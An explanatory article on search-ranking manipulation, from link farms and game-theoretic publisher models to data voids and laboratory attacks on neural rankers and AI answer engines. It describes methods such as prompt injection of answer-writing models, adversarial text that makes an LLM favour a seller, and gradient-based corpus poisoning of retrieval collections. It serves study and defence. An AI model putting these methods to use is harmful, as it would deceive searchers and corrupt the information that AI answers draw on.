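# Search-ranking manipulation and the promotion of misleading sources

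## How search systems rank pages and what counts as manipulation

Search-ranking manipulation is the practice of shaping web content, or the links and accounts around it, so that a search system ranks it higher than an honest assessment would. It targets search engines such as Google and Bing and, increasingly, AI answer engines, which search the web, select pages and use a language model to write one answer from them, usually with citations. People do it to sell products, damage or inflate reputations, spread political claims or, occasionally, play a prank. Farooq (2019), in *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*, dates the practice to the first search engines of the 1990s.

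A few ranking systems determine which web pages most searchers see, which makes each system a valuable target for manipulation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024), ruling in the federal government's antitrust case against Google, found that Google handled 89.2% of general search queries in 2020. Among its rivals, only Bing crawls the web and produces its own results, which Yahoo and DuckDuckGo also use.

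### One query, from the crawl to the results page

When a resident of Millbrook, an invented town, searches for "is Millbrook tap water safe", much of what decides the result has already happened. No central register of web pages exists, so a search engine has to find them by crawling. According to Google's guide to how its search works, a program called Googlebot fetches known pages, follows their links to new ones, and works through lists that site owners submit. It skips pages that are behind a login or whose owners forbid crawling. In the next stage, indexing, software analyses each page's text, title and images, groups near-duplicates, and picks one page to represent each group. It may then store the result in a huge database, the index, but Google doesn't guarantee any page a place or accept payment for one. A page outside the index cannot appear for any query, so honest publishers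 and manipulators alike must first get their pages indexed.

When the query arrives, the software corrects its spelling and adds synonyms, so that a page about "drinking water" can match a query that uses a different term. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the index holds hundreds of billions of the trillions of items that exist. Retrieval, a fast and rough match, narrows these to tens of thousands. Ranking systems then score several hundred of those in detail, and the reader sees about ten.

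The results page mixes these unpaid "organic" links with advertisements and boxes for flights, restaurants and the like. For some queries, the page starts with an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from the search results. According to Google's guide to its ranking systems, Google generally shows no more than two listings from one site. Anyone who wants to fill the page for a query therefore needs several sites, whether their own or other people's.

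### What an AI answer engine adds

On its own, a language model predicts text from its training data, which stop at some date and have gaps. The model may fill a gap with something plausible but false. The usual fix is grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described in its later ruling on remedies against Google. The software turns the user's prompt into search queries, sends them to a search engine and feeds the results to the model, which uses them to write a response, often with links.

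The rewriting step can turn one question into several searches. Google calls its version query fan-out and gives the example of a question about fixing a weedy lawn, which becomes several simultaneous searches, including "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed the same step in ChatGPT by reading the data that the site streams to the browser as it works. They ran 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, 20 times each between March and July 2026. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT made 1.45 searches per answer on average, found about 23 main candidate pages and cited 6.5. On a smaller set of 30 questions, the slower GPT-5.4 Thinking made 11.8 searches and found 74 candidates but cited only 7.8.

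ChatGPT did not search for the user's exact words in any of the GPT-5.5 runs. In about 70% of the runs on Chinese questions, it searched only in English, so a Chinese reader's answer can rest on pages optimised for English. Results were also unstable, with 44.5% of the candidate pages for a question appearing in only one of its 20 runs. Someone trying to manipulate an answer engine is therefore targeting queries written by the engine rather than the user, and can at best make a page more likely to appear.

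Which pages ChatGPT cites depends heavily on what its search retrieves. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, then replayed the questions to see the searches behind them. ChatGPT's own search had retrieved every page it cited. Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citation counts, while page properties such as length, headings and wording explained 2.8%. They used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, through OpenAI's programming interface, so the exact shares may not apply to the consumer product.

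There is some disagreement about whether AI engines select pages the same way ordinary search does. Google tells site owners that its AI features rely on its core ranking systems and that ordinary optimisation carries over. Chen and Koudas found that the engines, including Gemini, almost never retrieved the pages Google or Bing return. Both can be true because AI Overviews summarise the results of the main search, while Google grounds its Gemini models with a separate tool, FastSearch. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that FastSearch is faster because it retrieves fewer documents, but that its results are of lower quality than the full ranking. Google's guidance therefore probably applies better to AI Overviews than to the Gemini model that Chen and Koudas queried.

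The language model then writes an answer from the sources. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, compare this to the children's game of telephone: the model stands between the reader and the sources, small errors are introduced, and the job of judging whether a source deserves trust passes from the reader to the model. They doubt that many users click the links to check. The writing step is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model treats text on a page as an instruction instead of as content.

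The citation comes last, and it is weaker evidence of a page's influence than it seems. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines a citation as a reference to a web address that the platform identifies as supporting the response. But *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes that a link can appear beside a statement without supporting it. Chen and Koudas also found that 46% of the brand mentions they counted in ChatGPT's answers had no supporting page and apparently came from the model's training. So a link to a manipulator's page doesn't show that the page shaped the answer, and manipulation can also shape an answer without leaving a link.

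### The signals, and how people fake them

Google speaks of hundreds of ranking factors. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), call notes that became a trial exhibit, Kim named three fundamental signals: anchors (links that point to a page), body (the words on the page) and clicks. Together they produce a topicality score, which measures how well the page fits the query. A separate quality score, which the notes equate with trustworthiness, depends mostly on the site and barely changes from query to query. Google's lawyers were on the call, and Google had an interest in stressing how easily rivals could copy its methods, but the list of signals fits the testimony in the antitrust trial.

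The words on a page are the oldest ranking signal. Farooq explains that a common formula multiplies a search term's share of the words on a page by the term's rarity across all documents. Publishers can't change the rarity, but they fully control the share and can raise it by keyword stuffing, which means repeating the term over and over in the text, title or image descriptions.

Search engines treat a link from another site as a kind of recommendation, and they give more weight to links from sites that many others link to. This is the idea behind PageRank, Google's original ranking formula. A link farm fakes these recommendations with a set of pages that exist to link to one target. Search engines also treat the wording of a link as a description of the page it leads to, so whoever builds the farm also chooses how the target is described.

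Site reputation became a separate ranking signal because of content farms. According to Kim, these farms paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic, and Google set up a page-quality team in response some 17 years before the call. Reputation is harder to fake than words, but people can buy it. According to its spam policies, Google generally presumes that a new page matches the overall quality of its domain. Manipulators can exploit this by buying an expired domain that still has links pointing to it; Google's examples include casino content on a former elementary school's site. They can also get a respected site to host an article whose main purpose is to rank.

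Freshness affects ranking for only some queries. A search for "earthquake" might normally bring up advice on preparation, but after an earthquake, Google's systems favour news. Publishers can fake freshness with little effort by putting today's date on last year's text.

Newer signals come from neural rankers, which are models trained to score a document's relevance to a query by the meaning of the text as well as by shared words. They can match a page that contains none of the query's words, and repeating those words does less to raise a page's score. To manipulate these rankers, an author adjusts a page's wording until the score rises, whether or not a reader would learn anything from it. Mitra and colleagues describe a related risk for search engines that use a language model to label pages as relevant. A site owner could run a similar model privately and revise a page until that model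 labels it relevant. In 2024 they considered it an open question whether this would work.

Google also uses clicks in a signal called Navboost, which learns from 13 months of data on what people clicked after each query. Software can imitate these clicks. According to another U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, Google avoids simply predicting clicks, partly because they are "easily manipulated".

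### Helpful, self-serving and deceptive

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing a page or its surroundings so that search engines rank it higher, by legitimate or illegitimate means. Many of these changes help everyone, such as giving the page a clear title, making it load properly and putting the answer near the top. Black-hat SEO, or search spam, breaks a search engine's rules by faking the signals it uses to rank pages. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing and placing content so that AI answer engines cite or repeat it.

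A growing industry sells GEO advice, and a fair amount of it looks worthless. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions drew 18.1% more citations when they compared pages across websites. The advantage disappeared when they compared pages of the same website, because frequently cited websites use such blocks more often. The link between citations and how well a paragraph matched people's questions still held up. A match one standard deviation better was associated with 15.5% more citations.

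Anyone can write a page that fits the question. Suppose three pages are titled "Is Millbrook tap water safe to drink?", and each gives a direct answer in its first two sentences, above a table of test results. The town's water company publishes the first, with its latest measurements, and residents find what they need. A firm that sells water filters publishes the second, which uses correct figures from only the two worst months of the year and ends by offering filters for sale. Someone who wants to ruin the mayor publishes the third, with made-up laboratory results. Fit to the question gives a ranking system little basis for placing one page above another. Reputation and links might separate them, but both can be faked.

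The technique used to promote a page is weak evidence of whether the page is true or what its author wanted. A water company that bought links to lift its accurate page above a forged one would be spamming under Google's rules, while the forger might use no forbidden technique. Google defines spam by method and purpose, as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that the wording has explicitly covered AI answers since 15 May 2026. Apart from things like fake online tools, hardly any of the practices on Google's list depend on whether a page's claims are true. Text that sighted visitors cannot see may be a trick to gain rank or a description for blind readers, which Google allows.

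A page can also be false without anyone meaning it to be, as when the water company leaves last year's results up after a contamination. That page is misinformation, which is false or misleading content spread for any motive, though some writers use the word only for honest mistakes. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive, such as the forged laboratory results. The filter firm's page is hard to classify because it leaves a false impression using only correct numbers.

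Information integrity is the broader condition in which people can find accurate, attributable information and judge where it came from. It can fail even when every sentence on a page is true, as when the filter firm leaves its name off the page and readers don't know the source, which they need to judge the content.

### Four questions on which the harm depends

How much damage manipulation does depends on whether people can manipulate the rankings, whether they do, whether readers see the result, and whether it changes what they believe. All four conditions are necessary, so a forged water report, for example, can't mislead people if they never open it.

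Laboratory attacks test whether manipulation is possible. Researchers alter a document, run it through a ranking system or a language model, and measure how far it rises in the ranking or how often the model's answers repeat it. Field tests are closer to real conditions because researchers plant pages on the live web and check whether a deployed system picks them up. Neither method can show that anyone outside research uses these techniques.

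Evidence that people manipulate search rankings comes from measurements of spam on the web and from investigations that trace pages to their makers. Both methods miss operators who hide well, so their counts are better read as minimums.

Researchers use audits and browsing records to learn what people encounter when they search. In an audit, they send chosen queries to a deployed system and record the results. Browsing records show what real users searched for and opened. An audit could establish that a forged page ranks first for "is Millbrook tap water safe" without establishing that any resident ever searched for that.

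To test whether search results change beliefs, researchers randomly assign participants to see different rankings or answers and compare their views afterwards. Random assignment makes this the strongest design for establishing cause and effect, but it does not measure how often people outside the experiment see such rankings.

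## Theory: why ranking rewards manipulation

Search engines rank pages on signals that publishers can change, so any ranking rule gives publishers a reason to change them. Mathematical models can show how much a publisher stands to gain from this manipulation, and why a search engine would still have a problem even if it caught every spammer. They can't measure how much manipulation occurs.

### A link farm worked by hand

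PageRank scores a page by the scores of the pages that link to it. Scaled so that the average page scores 1, the formula is:

s(i) = (1 − c) + c × Σ s(j) / L(j)

Here s(i) is the score of page i, the sum runs over every page j that links to it, and L(j) is the number of links on page j. The damping factor c is usually 0.85. One way to picture it is a reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. A page's score reflects how often that reader lands on it. (The average is exactly 1 only if every page has at least one outgoing link.)

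A page with no incoming links still scores 0.15, and a link farm exploits this minimum. Suppose a spammer publishes 100 such pages, each with a single link to one target page. Each boosting page passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, for a total of 12.75, and the target's own 0.15 brings its score to 12.9. With k boosting pages, the target scores (1 − c)(1 + ck), where c is 0.85 in this example.

The spammer can do much better by linking the target back to its boosting pages, because most of the score that flows out then returns. If the target scores T, the boosting pages together hold 15 + 0.85T, and the target receives 85% of that plus its own 0.15:

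T = 0.15 + 0.85 × (15 + 0.85T)

The solution is T = 46.5, or (1 + ck)/(1 + c) in general. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) derives the same formula for a farm with no links from outside and proves that no other arrangement of the farm's pages gives the target a higher score.

The 101 pages of this farm have a combined score of 101, the same as 101 average pages. The farm only concentrates the score, leaving about 0.55 on each boosting page and the rest on the target. Influence under PageRank is therefore proportional to the number of pages someone publishes, and the spammer's main limit is the cost of domains and hosting.

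Spammers can gain more by cooperating. If two spammers with 100 boosting pages each link their targets to each other and remove the targets' links back to the boosting pages, each target scores 86. Larger alliances have bargaining problems. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example of ten farms with 1,000 to 10,000 boosting pages each, the largest farm's target scored lower in a ring of linked targets than it would have alone. All ten targets gained when every target linked to every other.

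These results apply to one formula, and Google now combines links with many other signals. Link farms with a perfectly regular structure are also easy to detect, so a careful spammer uses a less efficient one. One fix, TrustRank, lets score originate only from pages that people have vetted.

### Ranking as a game between publishers

Ranking can distort what people publish even when everyone is honest. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) treat publishers as players who choose what to write, and the search engine as a mediator whose ranking rule determines the reward for each choice. They test the probability ranking principle, the basis of most search systems, which puts the pages most likely to be relevant first. This is usually the best an engine can do with a fixed collection of pages, but on the web, publishers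 see the ranking and rewrite their pages in response.

Two publishers each write one page, on either topic A or topic B. Two-thirds of searches are about A and one-third are about B. The search engine puts a relevant page first, choosing at random if both are relevant, and each publisher's reward is the share of searches for which its page comes first. If both write about A, each gets half of two-thirds, or one-third. A publisher that switched to B would get all of B's searches, which is also one-third. Neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

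In this equilibrium a third of searchers find nothing, although everyone would have found a page if the publishers had split the topics. The price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the best possible outcome to the worst equilibrium, is 1.5 here. Ben Basat and colleagues proved that no ranking rule could lower that ratio in this version of the game.

A different ranking rule can help if pages can cover both topics. Suppose a mixed page is 95% as useful to readers as a dedicated one. Relevance ranking always puts the dedicated page first, so nobody writes the mixed page, and topic B can still go unserved. Now suppose the engine puts the mixed page first in 30% of searches for A when it competes with a dedicated page. Against a rival who writes only about A, a mixed page earns 0.95 × (1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3), or about 0.51, while a second page about A would earn 0.33. Both publishers end up writing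 mixed pages, every searcher finds an answer, and the price of anarchy falls to about 1.05. The rule makes the first result slightly worse in some searches, but it leads publishers to write pages that would not otherwise exist.

Differences in publishers' skill cause a similar failure. A publisher who is good at many topics may choose to write about a specialist's only topic if they are slightly better at it than the specialist. The specialist then has no readers, and nobody covers the other publisher's remaining topics. In this version of the model, the price of anarchy under relevance ranking can come arbitrarily close to 2. With two publishers, a search engine can keep it at or below 1.683 by choosing at random between pages of nearly equal quality.

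I don't think this justifies random ranking on the real web, where it would sometimes promote a spammer's page too.

The model also assumes that publishers earn exactly what readers gain. The forger of the Millbrook water report violates this assumption by benefiting when readers are misled. The result still shows that topics can go without a decent page even when nobody cheats. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, similarly conclude from this line of research that the effects of ranking incentives go well beyond the need to fight spam.

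### Copying the winner

Ben Basat and colleagues assume that publishers know how the engine ranks, but most real publishers see only the results. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) reports a contest among 52 students that tested how people respond in that situation. For each of 31 queries, five or six students wrote texts of up to 150 words, and a model they knew nothing about ranked the texts. The contest ran for eight rounds. After each round, the students saw the ranking and could revise their texts, and they earned course credit for ranking high.

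Raifer and colleagues found that losers copied the winners. Texts that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning drifted towards the previous winners on measures such as the share of query words, whether they had started above or below them. Winning texts also tended to become more repetitive, even though human checkers marked down keyword stuffing.

The drift was regular enough to predict. When a different text took first place, a model given only how each text had changed could classify texts as the new winner or losers with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for labeling every text a loser.

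Copying the winner is also a sensible strategy in theory. In a simple model, a text's score depends on one feature, such as how often it repeats the query, and falls on either side of a single best value. If a text at 0.2 loses to one at 0.6, the best value must lie above 0.2, so moving down is pointless, and moving past 0.6 takes more rewriting for an uncertain gain. Raifer and colleagues proved that moving towards the winner minimises a publisher's worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what it earned and what it could have earned had it known the ranking rule. Although the ranking model in their contest did not have this single-peaked shape, the students behaved as if it did.

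Software can also edit texts to raise their ranking. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that replaces one passage of a text with a passage from a higher-ranked rival. The program's texts rose further in the ranking than those of the students it competed with, and its edits, unlike the students', did not make the texts less relevant.

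Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025), in *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o to revise texts so that they would rank higher. The model did worst when shown only past winners and better when shown pairs or full lists of ranked texts, presumably because these also include losing texts. In replays of old contests, where the human rivals could not react to the model, the two best prompts scored between 0.24 and 0.35 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible climb. In live contests on 15 queries, they scored only 0.10 and 0.05, compared with 0.03 and −0.01 for the students. Human judges found 80% of the model's texts relevant, compared with about 65% of the students'.

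A publisher can copy the top-ranked page without knowing the ranking formula or the subject, so someone with a false story can do it as easily as an expert. None of these contests tested that directly, because the judges rated relevance and quality but did not check facts. Copying also reduces the variety of pages available to read. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) studies one possible remedy, ranking pages partly on how much they differ from the other results, which should make a near-copy of the top-ranked page less valuable.

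### When rivals hold back from attacking

With AI answer engines, a publisher can also add text designed to make the language model favour its product over a competitor's. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which each seller had a reason to attack in this way, but competing attacks pushed all of their products down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller does better by attacking whatever the others do, but all would do better if nobody attacked.

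Sellers meet again and again, though, so the fear of retaliation might restrain them. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models two firms that split a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs a and succeeds with probability p. A lone successful attacker takes the whole market. If both attacks succeed, the answers get so bad that users leave, and the firms share a market worth only β, which is less than 1. The average payoffs per period are:

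| What the firms do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 1/2 each |
| One attacks | Attacker: 1/2 + p/2 − a; victim: (1 − p)/2 |
| Both attack | 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − a each |

Suppose each firm holds back until the other attacks, and then attacks forever. Hu shows that the peace lasts if and only if

δ ≥ (p − 2a) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

where δ measures patience, as the value today of a dollar earned next period. For an attack that works half the time and costs 0.1, with β at 0.4, the threshold is 0.46. Firms that value next period's dollar at 46 cents or more leave each other alone. If the attack costs only 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.74. Milder retaliation deters less: if the victim strikes back only once, the first threshold rises from 0.46 to 0.6.

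Real attacks seem cheap for a firm competing over queries worth $100,000, since Hu cites earlier experiments that cost between $15 and $450 to run. When firms differ, whether they all keep refraining from attacks depends on the one with the most to gain from attacking, so a single impatient firm can end the cooperation.

Making attacks less likely to succeed can backfire in this model. With patience at 0.6, the cost at 0.02 and β at 0.2, the firms hold back if attacks succeed 90% of the time, because retaliation would usually wreck the market for both. If a better defence halves the success rate to 45%, both attacks would succeed together in only about 20% of periods. The firms then start attacking, because retaliation is much less frightening and a surprise attack is still profitable. They stop again only if the defence pushes the success rate below about 12%.

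Hu also argues that some limits on attack success are futile, because an attacker who can choose its success rate would pick a moderate one anyway. This conclusion is less certain than the backfire result, because the formula uses the same p for both firms. An attacker who chooses a weaker attack therefore also faces weaker retaliation, and it is hard to see why a rival would hold back. A shared p makes sense for the backfire result, since a defence built into the engine would weaken everyone's attacks.

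Hu also assumes that each firm can see whether the other attacked. Real firms see rankings and citations, and might mistake an ordinary change in an AI's answers for an attack. Hu notes that this makes mutual restraint harder to maintain than in the model. A scammer who plans to vanish after a few sales will not be deterred, because they have no future business to protect.

### How far the models can be trusted

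Most of these models treat the search engine as static. Ben Basat and colleagues fix the ranking rule for the whole game, and Hu does not model the platform as a player. Real search engines change their rules in response to spam, which can suddenly make a tactic worthless.

Many of the models also assume that publishers compete on a single fixed query. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) lets them compete on several queries with one page, in which case there may be no equilibrium. This matters for AI answer engines because they write their own searches, so publishers can only guess which queries they are competing for.

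Theorists disagree about whether competition between publishers settles down, even under a single ranking principle. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, proved that under relevance ranking, publishers who keep making improvements eventually reach an equilibrium. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, found that they often don't. In their model, unlike the earlier one, publishers want to rank first while staying close to their original text, so a modest change in publishers' aims may be enough to reverse the prediction.

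Costs are just as uncertain. Raifer and colleagues assume that editing costs almost nothing, and Hu's analysis requires a known cost for every attack. Language models have made text much cheaper to write, but the penalty for getting caught is harder to estimate. The models also assume that authors weigh costs against benefits, but some are pranksters or believers who would publish at a loss. The predicted direction of the incentives seems reliable to me only where experiments support it, as they do for copying the top-ranked page.

 

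### Data voids

These models all assume that publishers compete, but for some searches hardly any do. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for queries that return few or no useful results. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) contrast "basketball", which many people search for and write about, with "underwater basket weaving". A manipulator has to beat thousands of established pages to rank first for a popular query, but in a data void, a page with no inbound links and a PageRank score of 0.15 may rank first if it is the only one that matches.

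Ranking itself can help create voids. In the two-topic game above, both publishers cover the popular topic and leave the other uncovered. Someone with a political motive might cover the neglected topic even if a third publisher looking for traffic would not.

Most data voids do no harm because almost nobody searches for them. They become dangerous when something prompts many people to do so. The 2019 edition of *Data Voids* lists five types: breaking news, strategic new terms, outdated terms, fragmented concepts and problematic queries.

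Breaking news creates a void for a few hours, when people search for a name that reporters have only just learned. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, Google searches for his name brought up tweets that falsely linked him to antifa, a loose far-left movement. These voids close as news organisations publish their reports.

Manipulators who use strategic new terms fill the void before the public starts searching. They promote a phrase, publish pages about it, and wait for journalists or politicians to repeat it. For example, conspiracy theorists used "crisis actor" after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting to claim that victims' families were performers. When news reports repeated the phrase after the Parkland shooting in 2018, people who looked it up could find years of conspiracy material. Researchers have since invented their own terms to test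 whether search systems pick up planted pages.

Outdated terms create a gap in the opposite way, because writers stop using a phrase while the public keeps searching for it. "Asperger's syndrome" stopped being a separate diagnosis in the main American psychiatric manual in 2013, and newer medical guidance uses "autism spectrum disorder". This example illustrates only how the gap opens, not a known campaign to exploit it.

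Fragmented concepts arise when different groups use different words for the same thing. Someone who searches for "illegal aliens" is likely to find pages with different politics from those found by someone who searches for "undocumented immigrants". Both queries return plenty of results, but each can miss pages from the other side, and the searcher can't easily notice.

Problematic queries are ones that mostly attract people with an extreme view. In December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page denying it on the neo-Nazi site Stormfront. Historians had written a vast amount about the Holocaust, but they considered this question settled, so few had reason to write a page answering it. Deniers had a strong incentive to do so.

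## Laboratory attacks on systems that rank documents

A false page can rank first in a data void because nothing competes with it, but for most other queries it has to outscore good pages. Several research groups have tested how much rewording alone can raise a page's score in a neural ranker, and some of the changes they found are so small that readers hardly notice them.

### How text becomes a score

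Neural rankers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers. An embedding model then condenses the query into one list, or vector, and the passage into another. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) gives the usual formula for the score:

sim(q, p) = E(q) · E(p)

Here E(q) and E(p) are the two vectors, and the dot means multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. If the query's vector is (2, 1), a passage at (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7, and a passage at (1, 3) scores 5. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers. The search system can compute the passage vectors in advance, so this design can search millions of passages.

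A reranker processes the query and the document together and produces a single score, f(q, d). Because this is slow, engineers apply it only to a shortlist from a faster method, such as the word-matching formula BM25.

Training adjusts either kind of model until relevant documents score above irrelevant ones, but it does not guarantee that two texts with the same meaning get the same score. Replacing a word with a synonym changes the model's numerical input, so it can change the score even when the meaning stays the same. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute its gradient, which estimates how changing each token would affect the score, and use it to search for useful swaps instead of guessing.

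In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the ranking model's internals, such as its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and look at the output. That output may include scores, but a public search engine shows only the order of the results.

### Swapping words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, set out to raise a document by replacing a few words with synonyms. If d is the original and d′ the altered version, the attacker wants

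Rank(q, d′) < Rank(q, d), with Sim(d, d′) ≥ ε

where rank 1 is the top and Sim is another model's estimate of how similar the two texts are in meaning. The attacker sees only the order of results. PRADA therefore sends the ranker many queries, treats the top result for each as relevant, and trains an imitation of the ranker on those labels. The imitation's gradients show which words matter most. PRADA then tries synonyms for those words one at a time on the real ranker and keeps each swap that improves the rank.

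Wu and colleagues tested PRADA, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, on MS MARCO, a public collection of web texts and search queries. The documents started between 11th and 100th place. PRADA raised the rank of 96.7% of them by changing 4% of their words. One text about Japan's government rose from 60th to 35th after edits such as "constitution monarchy" for "constitutional monarchy". Keyword stuffing raised 93.1%, but changed 12.8% of the words. Human judges thought 85% of PRADA's documents were unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals and 6% of the stuffed ones. The synonyms did change the meaning somewhat, and the judges gave PRADA's texts 1.37 for consistency with the original, on a scale where 2 means complete consistency.

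The imitation ranker seems to matter less than the trial and error. The attack still raised 94.7% of documents when random directions replaced the imitation ranker's gradients, but only 39.6% when it did not test synonyms one by one. On the live web, an attacker would have to wait for the search engine to crawl the page again for each test.

Success here also means any rise in rank, even by one place. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) reran PRADA on short passages with a different ranker. The attack raised 59.8% of the passages that started between 51st and 100th, but only 1.2% reached the top ten.

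### Adding phrases and sentences

Other attacks leave the original text alone and add something to it. The attacker looks for an addition v that satisfies

Rank(q, d ⊕ v) ≤ k

where ⊕ means inserting v into the document and k is the target position, such as 10. The earliest of these attacks add trigger phrases, which are short strings of tokens, usually at the start. Brittle-BERT picks whatever tokens raise the score, and the result often reads as gibberish. PAT uses an imitation ranker and also requires the phrase to be fluent. Some rerankers are open to a simpler trigger. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, cite work in which inserting words such as "relevant" and "true" manipulated rerankers whose own input template contained similar words.

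Later attacks insert whole sentences. IDEM has a language model write up to 500 sentences that connect the document to the query, and picks the best. EMPRA starts from the document's own content and moves step by step towards the query in vector space, then turns the result into sentences. AttChain has a language model rewrite longer stretches of the document, checking the document's rank as it goes.

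*Led to Mislead* introduces CRAFT, which trains language models to write sentences that raise a document's rank when inserted into it. First, an existing model reads the query, the target document and the five top-ranked passages, and proposes sentences to insert. The ranker scores each version, and the model has up to five rounds to improve. It may not write sentences that answer the query outright. Bigdeli and colleagues kept only the sentences that greatly improved the document's rank and used them to train two other language models. They then trained these models further on pairs of sentences, one that had moved the document into the top ten and one that had left it just outside. The whole process ran on one server with four graphics cards.

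They trained on 800 MS MARCO queries and tested on 200 others. For each query, they attacked five passages ranked between 51st and 100th, and the bottom five in a list of 1,000. The table gives results for the stronger of the two CRAFT models. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the language model GPT-2, so lower perplexity means more fluent text. Acceptability is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the text is well formed.

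| Attack | Reached top ten from 51st–100th | Reached top ten from the bottom | Perplexity | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | – | – | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | 1.2% | 0.0% | 118.4 | 0.5 |
| Brittle-BERT | 12.9% | 4.2% | 135.3 | 0.2 |
| PAT | 1.4% | 0.1% | 54.7 | 0.5 |
| IDEM | 32.1% | 8.3% | 43.7 | 0.7 |
| EMPRA | 43.5% | 10.7% | 40.0 | 0.6 |
| AttChain | 34.5% | 12.2% | 46.5 | 0.6 |
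| CRAFT | 44.5% | 22.2% | 42.5 | 0.8 |

CRAFT improves on EMPRA mainly in how natural its text looks and in how far it raises the bottom passages, which rose by 940 places on average. Its lead on the easier passages is too small to mean much. On two other sets of queries, from the TREC Deep Learning competitions, it moved about 80% of the easier passages and 54% to 57% of the bottom ones into the top ten.

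The text added in a successful attack is typically bland. For a query about filling out an income tax return, CRAFT took a passage on the tax status of people employed by a congregation and added an opening sentence about checking each section of a return carefully. The passage rose from 72nd to 4th in the ranking.

The same inserted sentences also worked on rankers that CRAFT had not trained against, though less well on RankZephyr, the only one built from a large language model. On RankZephyr, 19% of the easier MS MARCO passages and 5.6% of the bottom ones reached the top ten. Bigdeli and colleagues say that the trained model needs no further access to the ranker under attack. However, their procedure for producing each attack still uses a ranker to score every candidate sentence and keeps the best one, so an attacker would need at least a similar ranker to do the scoring.

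Some of the bottom passages are also odd choices to promote because their topics don't match the query. CRAFT failed, for example, to raise a passage about waiting times for disability hearings in the ranking for a query about the length of a day on Venus. A language model attributed 67 of 100 failures with bottom passages to this kind of mismatch. Among 100 failures with the easier passages, the most common problem, in 40 cases, was that the new sentence repeated what the passage already said.

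### Relevant text as a carrier

CRAFT adds a relevant sentence to a document that the attacker wants people to see. Tamber and Lin also tried the reverse, inserting an arbitrary sentence into a passage that already answered the query. They tested five embedding models, four rerankers and two language models that judged relevance by grading each passage from 0 to 3.

A passage with a random sentence at the end still ranked in the top five 54% to 84% of the time with the embedding models and 88% to 97% with the rerankers. When the sentence was at the start, GPT-4o gave the passage a perfect score of 3 in 53% of cases and at least a 2 in 98%. With most of the embedding models and rerankers, passages containing hateful sentences ranked about as well as those containing random ones. GPT-4o scored passages with hateful sentences lower, giving them a perfect score in 41% of cases, compared with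 63% for passages with random sentences of similar length.

How much of this is an error is debatable, because a passage that answers the question still does so with one stray sentence added, and a human grader might also give it a high score. The danger is that the stray sentence also reaches the reader, or a language model writing an answer from the results. An attacker also doesn't need to copy a top-ranked passage. When Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write relevant passages of about 200 words and then inserted a random sentence, GPT-4o as judge gave every passage a perfect score. One reranker, RankT5, put them first 56% of the time.

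Keyword stuffing still works on some neural rankers. Tamber and Lin put the query three times in front of random words in random order, and the embedding models ranked the result in the top five in 53% to 75% of attempts. GPT-4o never rated these texts 2 or higher, although a subtler trick did fool it, so a system that uses several kinds of model might catch more than any one of them would. Larger models weren't consistently harder to fool.

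### One passage for many queries

The attacks so far promote one document for one query. Corpus poisoning adds a few new passages to a collection so that they turn up for many queries, including ones the attacker has never seen. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, look for the passage a with the highest average score over a set of sample queries Q:

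a = argmax (1/|Q|) Σ E(q) · E(a)

In one white-box attack, the attacker starts with an ordinary passage of 50 tokens. At each step, the attacker picks a token at random, uses the gradient to find 100 possible replacements, tests them, and inserts the best one. After 5,000 steps the passage is nonsense, but its vector is close to what the queries have in common. To reach a wider range of queries, the attacker sorts them into groups and makes one passage for each group.

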